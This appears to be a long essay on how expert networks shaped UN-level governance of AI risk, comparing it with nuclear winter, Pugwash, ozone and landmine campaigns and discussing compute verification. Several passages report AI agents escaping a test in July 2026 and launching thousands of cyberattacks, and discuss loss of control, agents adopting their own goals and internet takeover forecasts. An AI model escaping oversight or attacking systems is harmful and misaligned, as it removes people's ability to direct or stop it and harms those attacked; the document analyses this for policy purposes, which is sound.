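Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the methods behind modern AI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he concluded that AI as capable as people might be much closer than most researchers had thought, and began saying so publicly. In May 2023, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

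Governments responded quickly. Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI that July, and in November it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration. Governments at the summit also backed a scientific review chaired by Bengio.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well the known safeguards work, and it makes no policy recommendations. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers, but the 96 experts who worked on it had the final say over the text. The United States did not back the 2026 edition.

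The writers disagreed about loss of control over AI, the danger that had brought many of them together. The 2025 edition records that some experts thought it implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. By Haas's definition the group is a weak epistemic community, because its members lack a shared belief about cause and effect. They could still tell governments with some authority that the question was open, which was probably enough to keep governments discussing it. A binding limit on AI development would be much harder to justify on that basis.

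### Unofficial dialogues and the call for red lines

Bengio also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings modelled on Pugwash between Chinese and Western scientists. The other convenors included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The scientists first met near Oxford in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

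Experts meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed *red lines* for AI. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive the people responsible for it. Their statement compared international cooperation on AI safety with scientific contacts during the Cold War.

It is hard to tell whether these meetings have changed any government's policy. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Specialists from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, had been discussing military AI in separate unofficial talks since 2019. The presidents' advisers may well have heard the idea from them, but neither leader needed much persuading to keep nuclear weapons under human control,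 and the public record does not show what part the specialists played.

On 22 September 2025, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly, as world leaders gathered in New York. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including Bengio and several other Nobel and Turing prize winners. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and on ways to enforce them.

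The Beijing scientists had named their red lines. The 2025 call left that choice to governments, although its organisers suggested examples. People could therefore sign it whether they worried most about mass surveillance or about an AI that copies itself. The drawback was that no government had to accept or reject a particular limit. With only weeks left before the deadline, governments at the UN had not begun to negotiate such an agreement.

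### How governments created the scientific panel

The UN's own process began in October 2023, when Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 people. The body's final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. That month, governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology.

Most governments probably had stronger reasons to agree than fear of losing control of AI. The advisory body had looked at seven leading efforts to govern AI outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. A UN forum would give those countries a voice, and many also wanted help with computing power, training and access to AI. The scientists' warnings might not have won so much support in the General Assembly without this demand for a fairer share of the technology.

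Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and submits a list of 40 names to the General Assembly, which appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs were Bengio and Ressa.

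The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The resolution requires these to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and limits them to non-military uses of AI. Members may compare how well different safeguards work, for example, but may not assess autonomous weapons or tell governments to license AI companies. Governments approve the summaries of the IPCC, the climate panel, but they do not approve the AI panel's findings. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN secretariat provides support but does not direct the science.

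In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's first members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach by the UN, although two of the panel's members are American. The United States had sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI less than two years earlier, under President Biden, but the Trump administration rejects international control of the technology.

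The United States could not stop the panel because the Assembly decides by majority. Nine months later in Geneva, American and Russian opposition was enough to weaken the mandate on autonomous weapons. The panel's limited powers also help explain the difference. It can't prescribe anything, so its opponents had little to lose, and the United States might have fought much harder against an Assembly vote on limits to AI development.

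### What the panel has reported

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, three months after its first meeting in person. The report covers seven subjects, from the state of AI science to economic effects, human rights and child safety. The panel's central warning, according to the summary on its *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep up with what AI systems can do. The panel also notes that governments need good evidence before they regulate, but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

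Bengio's earlier report had made the same point about timing. Haas would expect such continuity when a member of a network moves into an official post. This continuity also means that the two reports are not fully independent, so a government should not count them as two separate confirmations.

On 21 September the panel published its first brief, on the risk of losing control of AI. It did so in response to a security incident that summer involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The panel found that the main risk factors had occurred together in a real system, not only in a laboratory. It also concluded that containing one incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable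 agents, and that present training methods may lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety. It suggested that AI safety might now be a question of collective security, and not only of how companies are run. This was a bold suggestion, because "collective security" is a term used by the Security Council and the panel is not allowed to discuss military AI.

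The ban on prescribing policy seems to have had a limited effect on the brief. It reviews methods that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, said when the brief came out that existing safeguards needed adapting and new ones were needed. A minister could easily read this as advice. But the panel did not say which rules governments should adopt or who should enforce them.

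### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, led by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It was open to every government and to companies, academics and campaign groups. The Dialogue has no power to negotiate a treaty, and the United Nations describes it as a place to discuss cooperation and share experience. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of several themes, alongside the social and economic effects of AI and the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't.

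The co-chairs published a summary in September, which recorded the discussion without committing the participants to anything. They noted that governments still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers almost everything a treaty would have to settle.

Governments have given the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, a harder task. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI. The panel's next annual report will inform the discussion, and the results will go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

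### On the agenda, without a treaty

Both efforts have achieved only the first of the four outcomes. Autonomous weapons have been on a formal agenda since 2013, and general AI risk now has a permanent panel and a regular meeting of governments. Neither subject yet has a UN treaty that governments could comply with or abandon. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of mostly European states, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024, but the convention deals mainly with human rights and democracy and exempts national security.

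The expert networks deserve more credit for the talks on autonomous weapons than for the AI panel. No government was proposing weapons talks in 2009, and most of the steps that followed can be traced to the people who asked for them. On AI, Bengio and his colleagues made the risk respectable and showed that scientists from rival countries could write a joint assessment. But Guterres had his own reasons for wanting a UN body, as did the 118 countries that other initiatives had left out. The UN would probably have created some forum on AI without the scientists, but it might have paid much less attention to loss of control.

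Neither autonomous weapons nor AI governance has a fully secure place on the UN agenda. The mandate on autonomous weapons runs until 2028, when the same governments can refuse to renew it. The General Assembly could continue the panel and the Dialogue by majority vote, but it cannot make the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, act on what they produce.

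## How expert advocacy provokes opposition

The United States voted against the UN's AI panel even though the panel cannot tell governments what to do. Expert networks often meet resistance like this once officials start to listen to them. *Backlash* is organised opposition that a network's advocacy or success provokes. Opponents may attack the network's members, its evidence, its choice of forum or the idea that rivals should cooperate at all. Some critics accept that there is a danger but think the network has focused on the wrong one.

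### Attacks on the members

After his plan for international control failed, Oppenheimer chaired the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 they recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and President Truman overruled them. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his communist friends and relatives as well as his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Officials had known about most of these ties when they cleared him in 1947. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed in June 1954 by four votes to one. The government annulled the decision in 2022.

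Pugwash came under suspicion next. In 1961 the staff of the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page analysis of the conferences, and the Federation of American Scientists reprinted its 15 conclusions. The staff wrote that the Soviet delegates were disciplined party representatives with far more political experience than the Americans, who attended as individuals. They complained that the American public had never seen the full proceedings, although Khrushchev had received them. They also thought the tone of the meetings weakened American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression.

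The staff were largely right about the Soviet delegation, which party officials did choose and instruct. They had less reason to assume that influence could run only from East to West. Three years later, Americans used the same conferences to argue Soviet scientists out of their faith in missile defence. Some later critics also described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft and colleagues find good evidence that the Soviet bloc tried to influence Western debates, but think its effect on policy is far from clear.

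The subcommittee also investigated the chemist Linus Pauling, who in 1958 had given the United Nations a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists. He refused to say who had helped him collect the signatures. The Press' *PRO-SOVIET BIAS* (1961), a short New Zealand newspaper report, records that the senators accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias". Thomas Dodd, the subcommittee's acting chairman, argued reasonably in *THE CASE OF DR. PAULING* that a petition is a public act, so its organisers have no right to anonymity. He also called it preposterous to suggest that the subcommittee would punish anyone, but this did little to reassure scientists who had seen Oppenheimer lose his position.

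Critics of AI safety groups question their funding more than their loyalty. For years the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was probably the largest funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI, and it also paid for fellowships that placed advisers in Congress. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, a leading AI company. The foundation's former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump's adviser David Sacks describes a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

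Dependence on one donor is a weakness, because researchers who hope for another grant have a reason not to question the donor's priorities. But it does not show that their warnings are false. Cyrus Eaton funded Pugwash, for example, and his money did not make the group wrong about missile defence.

Critics also say that the warnings help the leading companies. A safety rule that cost every AI developer $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion, but half from a start-up with $100 million. In September 2026, after a burst of public warnings, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", tied partly to growing competition from open-source AI.

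Trump made almost the opposite complaint. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026). It is hard to see how the same rules could both protect these companies and ruin them.

The best evidence against the charge of self-interest comes from people who gave something up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". In the same post, quoted in a broadcast on the American public television station OPB, he said that executives soften their language in public and express more fear in private. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere,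 but a company can still profit from a warning its staff sincerely believe. That profit would not make the warning false, just as DuPont's interest in selling substitutes for CFCs did not make the ozone science wrong.

### Attacks on the evidence

In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block most of the sunlight after a nuclear war. In several of their scenarios, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. They called this *nuclear winter*. Their findings implied that a country that launched a nuclear attack could destroy itself even if its enemy never fired back.

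Sagan, who presented the television series *Cosmos*, announced the finding on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans. The next day he told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished it were only a ghost story (Fellman, *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*). The scientific paper did not appear in *Science* until 23 December.

Critics objected to the timing of the publicity. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, complained that a paid publicity campaign had begun before other scientists could read the study, and compared this to stock-market manipulation. The comparison was unfair, because about a hundred scientists had already gone over the work at a closed meeting that April. But outsiders who doubted the headlines had to wait nearly eight weeks to check the study's method.

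Sagan also based a policy proposal on the most uncertain part of the work. He suggested that there might be a threshold for nuclear winter at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, and argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below it. The threshold was awkward for supporters of Reagan's missile defence. If the Soviet Union fired 8,000 warheads and a defence stopped nine out of ten, 800 would still explode, which might be enough to cause a nuclear winter.

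Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that the physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of missile defence, took the nuclear winter findings as a personal affront and argued against Sagan before Congress. In 1984 a small group of physicists and astronomers founded the George C. Marshall Institute to support missile defence. The institute pressed news organisations to balance critical stories with favourable ones, and later used the same tactic against climate science, much as the CFC industry had fought the ozone findings. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that the missile defence lobby first attacked Sagan and then science in general.

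The first forecasts turned out to be too severe, at least as a description of the average. The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds, seasons or heat from the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider concluded from a three-dimensional model that the worst global outcomes were extremely unlikely. Two decades later, Alan Robock and colleagues, sometimes including Toon, returned to the question with modern climate models.

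| Date | Model | Estimated effect of a large war |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | One column of air, no oceans | Land temperatures of −15 to −25°C, a fall of up to about 35°C |
| 1986 | Three-dimensional atmosphere | An average fall of roughly 10 to 15°C on land in the northern middle latitudes after a July war, and much less after a winter one |
| 2007 | Atmosphere and ocean together | A fall of 7 to 8°C averaged over the whole world, lasting for years |

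These figures measure different things, so the last row does not necessarily describe milder cooling than the second. A global average includes the oceans, which cool slowly, and Robock's team found summer cooling of more than 20°C over large parts of North America. Even the cooling estimated in 1986 would have ruined harvests. The critics were right that Sagan had presented an early result too confidently, but a large nuclear war would still have been dangerous for the country that started it.

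Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988) suggests that political interests shaped the whole debate, including the assumptions in the models and the criticisms of them. The Defense Department eventually accepted that the effect was possible but drew the opposite lesson from Sagan's. According to Penguin Random House's summary of Lawrence Badash's history *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, the department claimed that its arms build-up would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter.

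Opponents of AI safety advocates also call the danger speculative. On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and linked the idea to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for slower development two days earlier. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm. Huang had a commercial interest in the question because Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need.

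The president had sounded different in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks. He told a reporter, "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*), though he also worried about falling behind China. In the less than seven weeks between the two statements, the evidence of danger had not weakened, but the proposed remedy had become more expensive. Technology stocks fell on the morning of his posts.

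AI researchers can point to a real incident, whereas nobody could test nuclear winter without a war. But the more alarming claims about AI go well beyond that incident. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet, a forecast that people can check by September 2027. If nothing of the kind looks possible by then, his opponents will probably use the forecast against the whole field, as Sagan's critics did with his.

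### Attacks on the forum

Some governments object less to the evidence than to the forum where experts want to discuss it. In July 2001 John Bolton, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, told the UN conference on small arms that the United States would not accept limits on civilian gun ownership or a ban on supplying arms to rebel groups. He also opposed international support for advocacy by non-governmental organisations, which he considered undemocratic. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, had gained UN accreditation in 1996 and sent representatives to the talks.

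The conference worked by consensus, and negotiators dropped both measures. Its president, Camilo Reyes of Colombia, publicly blamed "the concerns of one State". The outcome was weak partly because armies need guns, but domestic opposition in one country also led negotiators to drop specific clauses that most other delegations wanted.

American officials now object more broadly to AI talks at the UN. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump also argues that limits on AI could let China overtake the United States, ABC News reported.

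The new UN bodies were never likely to control anything. Pavlina Pavova, a UN policy specialist, said in CyberScoop's *UN seeks to build consensus on ‘safe, secure and trustworthy’ AI* that they could at best build confidence. Kratsios may have been thinking of what they could become, since framework conventions often lead to binding protocols. A government that wants to avoid binding limits therefore has some reason to resist at the first step, when resisting is easy.

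James Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, said in the same article that the countries building and using the most AI may ignore advice from experts in countries that use little of it. He compared such advice to passengers "telling you how to drive the bus". The comparison explains why Washington might not listen, but it is a weaker argument that Washington shouldn't, because countries that use little AI could also be harmed by it.

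### Attacks on cooperation

An expert network may persuade rival companies that they are all moving too fast, but the law may still forbid them to slow down together. The National Society of Professional Engineers faced a similar problem when it barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the society and held that anyone who thought competition was dangerous should take that argument to Congress.

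Four subscribers to AI services made a similar case on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They say the agreement largely took shape on 12 September. Amodei published his essay that day, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying customers nationwide.

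Amodei had anticipated the problem and used his essay to ask the American government for a "narrow waiver" so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the work did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. He may have meant to show urgency, but his reply could also help the plaintiffs, who have to prove that the companies made an agreement and did not merely share an opinion in public.

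The complaint also cites a statement that senior staff at several AI companies signed in July. The statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a worldwide effort. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for rules (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

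The law therefore seems to allow a company to pause alone, which is the choice companies are least likely to make. A company that pauses for six months can lose customers to the other three. All four could pause without losing ground to each other, but that takes an agreement. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements controlled its safety. On this view, the companies should ask elected officials to slow them all down. That position is reasonable, but it offers little help when the president calls the danger a hoax.

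### Objections from people left out

Expert networks tend to draw their members from rich countries and a few universities, which can provoke opposition from people elsewhere. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, published a ranking that placed Brazil, China and India among the five largest sources of greenhouse gases. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, replied in a 1991 pamphlet, *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, that the calculation behind the ranking concealed a political choice.

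Oceans and forests absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, so ranking countries by what remains in the air requires deciding how to divide credit for the part absorbed. Measurement cannot show which division is fair. Suppose two countries have equal populations, one emits 90 units and the other 10, and nature absorbs 50. The institute divided the credit in proportion to emissions, which would leave the first country responsible for 45 units and the second for 5. Agarwal and Narain wanted to divide it equally per person, which would leave the first country responsible for 65 units and the second for none, with some of its credit unused.

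Objections can improve an agreement. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries with the cost of complying, and both had joined by 1992. Atmospheric chemists had told governments which gases to control, but their research could not determine who should pay.

Many of the 118 countries that were not part of earlier AI governance efforts worry more about missing AI's benefits than about losing control of it. Tiffany Saade, who advises the Lebanese government on AI, told CyberScoop that trust was a major theme of the UN discussions for countries with fewer resources. She thinks the new bodies exist to include these countries, since AI will soon affect their people too.

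Some AI researchers also think the safety network has chosen the wrong problem. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored existing harms such as worker exploitation, data theft and the growing power of a few companies. A government that focuses on future catastrophes may have less time for people denied a loan or a job by a faulty system.

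That competition for attention is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI did not make participants less concerned about present harms. But the critics were mainly worried about governments and funders, and a survey is weak evidence of how a ministry divides its budget.

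### The democratic objection

Nobody elected Sagan, Meselson or Bengio. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI and biotechnology, including officials from Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. One interviewee described persuading a senior congressional aide to change a small piece of wording in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on ethics. The member of Congress, he said, "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues".

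Voters could not have known about the decision, and the politician who answered to them had little part in it, though the research may well have been worth the money. Other interviewees worried that officials defer too readily to technical experts and that scientists overestimate how well they understand policy. One interviewee did not want policy "shaped by the lived experiences of a few".

Experts can also agree with one another and still be badly wrong. In early 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke stayed low, and he later listed the forecast among his mistakes. The worst predictions about acid rain's effect on West Germany's forests did not come true either. If governments slowed AI development because of a mistaken warning, people might wait longer for new medicines, and no one could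 identify the patients who died because of the delay.

A network can fairly answer that its opponents are seldom more democratic. A few scientists founded the Marshall Institute, and Sacks is an appointed adviser. Elected governments also made the final decision in nearly every case where experts advised on a treaty. But this defense holds only if politicians understand what they are deciding and can hear from people outside the network. It does not justify the aide's change of wording, and it is a weak defense of secret advice in general. Dodd's demand for disclosure was sound in principle, though his subcommittee applied it badly.

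### What limited the damage

Pugwash survived partly because its leaders said less in public than some of their supporters wanted. In September 1959 Eaton urged them to endorse Khrushchev's call for complete disarmament. Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American organiser, refused because the conferences had to seem neutral to bring scientists together. The Ford Foundation had meanwhile turned down a request for money, apparently because it found Pugwash too political. The Americans' public break with Eaton in 1960 made it easier to find respectable support.

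This caution also led the organisers to conceal a fact to protect their reputation. They left Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist, out of the official count for the first conference, so most histories give 22 participants when there were 23. The Senate staff suspected them of this kind of concealment.

Powerful supporters probably helped more. By 1961 President Kennedy's advisers were attending the Pugwash conferences, and senators could not easily call the meetings subversive when the White House found them useful. Staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee tried again in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), but by then the talks on missile defence were under way. Retired generals later gave the landmine campaign similar protection, because it is much harder to accuse a network of naivety about war when former commanders have endorsed its proposal.

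Nuclear winter research recovered some of its standing because climate scientists corrected the early estimates themselves. Schneider took the danger seriously and had no wish to help Teller, so other scientists could accept his milder figures without suspecting a political motive. The correction weakened Sagan's authority somewhat but made the field's estimates more reliable.

### Whether the opposition changed policy

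The attacks on individual experts often did them lasting harm but had less effect on the policies they favoured. The United States was already building the hydrogen bomb when Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. The investigation of Pauling did not prevent a ban on most nuclear tests in 1963, and he received the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn. Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat shared the prize in 1995.

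Nuclear winter had no clear effect on American policy in either direction. Congress kept funding missile defence research, but the Marshall Institute deserves little credit for that because the president already supported the programme. According to Smithsonian magazine, Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. He may have meant it, but praising a famous American was also diplomatically useful.

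The small arms conference is better evidence, because one government removed clauses that other delegations had accepted. The clearest possible case on AI is an executive order that Trump was due to sign in May 2026. He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand because he disliked the text and feared it would reduce the American lead over China (Associated Press 2026). He issued an order the following month. Hostility to safety advocates may have contributed to the delay, but he gave a reason that sceptics of expert influence would expect from any government in a technological race.

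Some of the effect probably goes unseen, because people who fear an attack keep quiet. The director of the NASA centre where three of the nuclear winter scientists worked raised objections because he was afraid of angering the Reagan administration, and Sagan had to talk him out of them. Some climate scientists, after years of personal attacks, now tend to stress the mildest forecasts. One official told Nathan and Hyams that talk of global catastrophe scared senior leaders, and suggested the phrase "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that within a few years he could describe his work to a general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Those interviews were in 2019 and 2020, well before AI became a partisan issue in Washington, so ordinary professional caution may explain much of what the two men said.

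## Which earlier cases AI resembles

AI has something in common with each of the four earlier cases, but none is a close match. A few companies lead AI development, as a few led CFC production. Governments see AI as important to national power, as they do nuclear weapons. Inspectors would face the same difficulty in a data centre as in a vaccine factory, because the equipment looks the same whether its purpose is harmless or dangerous. Autonomous weapons are closer to landmines, so the table covers only the most capable general-purpose AI.

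| Feature | Ozone | Missile defence | Biological weapons | Landmines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | Broad by 1986, except on the cause of the ozone hole | American strategists divided | Broad on low military value, divided on inspections | Broad on injuries, poor figures on numbers of mines | Divided over loss of control |
| Who had to change | Five main producers in four countries | Two governments | A few governments, though many others could start | More than 50 producing countries | Perhaps ten companies and their governments |
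| Substitute | Expensive, and not ready for every use in 1987 | More missiles | Nuclear weapons, for those that had them | Antivehicle mines and hand-triggered devices | Weaker AI for some uses, none for staying ahead |
| Military and commercial value | Commercial, about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue | Military, but doubtful in practice | Low military value, large civilian industry | Modest military value, little profit | Very high for both |
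| Verification | Fairly easy, since the gases show up in the air | Fairly easy by satellite | Very hard | Fairly easy, from victims and fragments | Possible for large data centres, hard for software |
| Victims or striking event | The ozone hole | Fear of nuclear war | Few known victims | Thousands of amputees | AI agents escaped from a test in July 2026 |
| Speed of change | Slow | Years | Slow until modern genetics | Very slow | Months |

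### Few companies, but no easy substitute

There is no agreed list of companies at the frontier of AI. The subscribers who sued over an alleged slowdown in September 2026 named four American companies, and adding their closest American and Chinese rivals brings the total to perhaps ten. Chesterman (2026) emphasises in *Architecture Without an Architect?* how much such companies decide for themselves, including what to build, how fast, and when to release it.

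Even fewer companies control the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory used with them. A government that wanted to limit AI could therefore start with fewer companies than the Montreal negotiators had to consider.

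In other respects AI is a much harder case than ozone. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. AI models are also easier to copy than CFC factories, because anyone who obtains a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run it on their own chips. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and help for the countries that would bear the costs. The alternatives to advanced AI are at best partial. A hospital may manage with a weaker or more specialised system, but a company or army that wants to stay ahead of its rivals cannot.

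AI is also harder to assess because it changes quickly. The CFCs on sale in 1987 were the same ones Molina and Rowland warned about in 1974, so the early research still applied. A study of an AI model, however, may be out of date within months. Trade talks suggest that large negotiations move slowly. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months in the round that began in 1986.

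Chesterman thinks major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and treats the Montreal Protocol as a rare case of swift action. The landmine and biological weapons treaties are also exceptions, since neither followed a world war or a single disaster, but they didn't create powerful institutions. A narrow agreement on AI may not need a catastrophe, though an international agency with its own inspectors probably would need a large shock.

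### Would a country pause if its rival did?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight features and judges it harder to control on most of them. The ratings are one consultant's opinion, and they leave out ozone and landmines. Still, Dasdan makes a good point that governments can gain prestige by leading in AI, whereas they have to hide biological weapons.

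Dasdan argues that the AI race is plausibly a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Dasdan allows that it may instead be a problem of trust, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Which one it is depends partly on how dangerous leaders think the race is.

Suppose a country values winning the race at 10, a joint pause at 6, a tied race at 2 and being left behind at 0. If any country races, there is also some risk of a catastrophe, which would leave every country at −100 regardless of who was winning. The table shows the country's average result.

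| | 1 per cent risk of catastrophe | 10 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 | 6 |
| The country races alone | 8.9 | −1 |
| Both race | 1 | −8.2 |
| Only the rival races | −1 | −10 |

At a 1 per cent risk, the country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so a treaty would need penalties. At 10 per cent, it would rather pause if its rival does too, and it mainly needs a reliable way to check that the rival has paused. With these invented numbers, the country's preference changes at a risk of about 3.6 per cent.

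An expert assessment could therefore change the policy of a government that cared only about its own interests. But specialists still disagree so widely about the risk of losing control of AI that a leader could find support for either view.

### Checking an AI agreement

Most proposals would limit *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because inspectors can count chips. In Koopmanschap and Barten's outline, inspectors would monitor the chips that governments declare, track new ones from the factory, and search for hidden ones.

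Watching declared sites is the most practical part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, although the most demanding audits, meant to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous checks on chips and the shutdown of any whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would then not have to guess an owner's intentions, the problem that worried Oppenheimer's board in 1946. Owners would have to accept that some very expensive equipment might stand idle.

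Hidden chips are harder to deal with. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Satellites can reliably detect only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more. The last column below assumes each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Chips | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach the limit |
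|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months |

A government could therefore reach the limit in a month at a site that looked unremarkable from above. It would first need to get the chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government tried hard to hide it.

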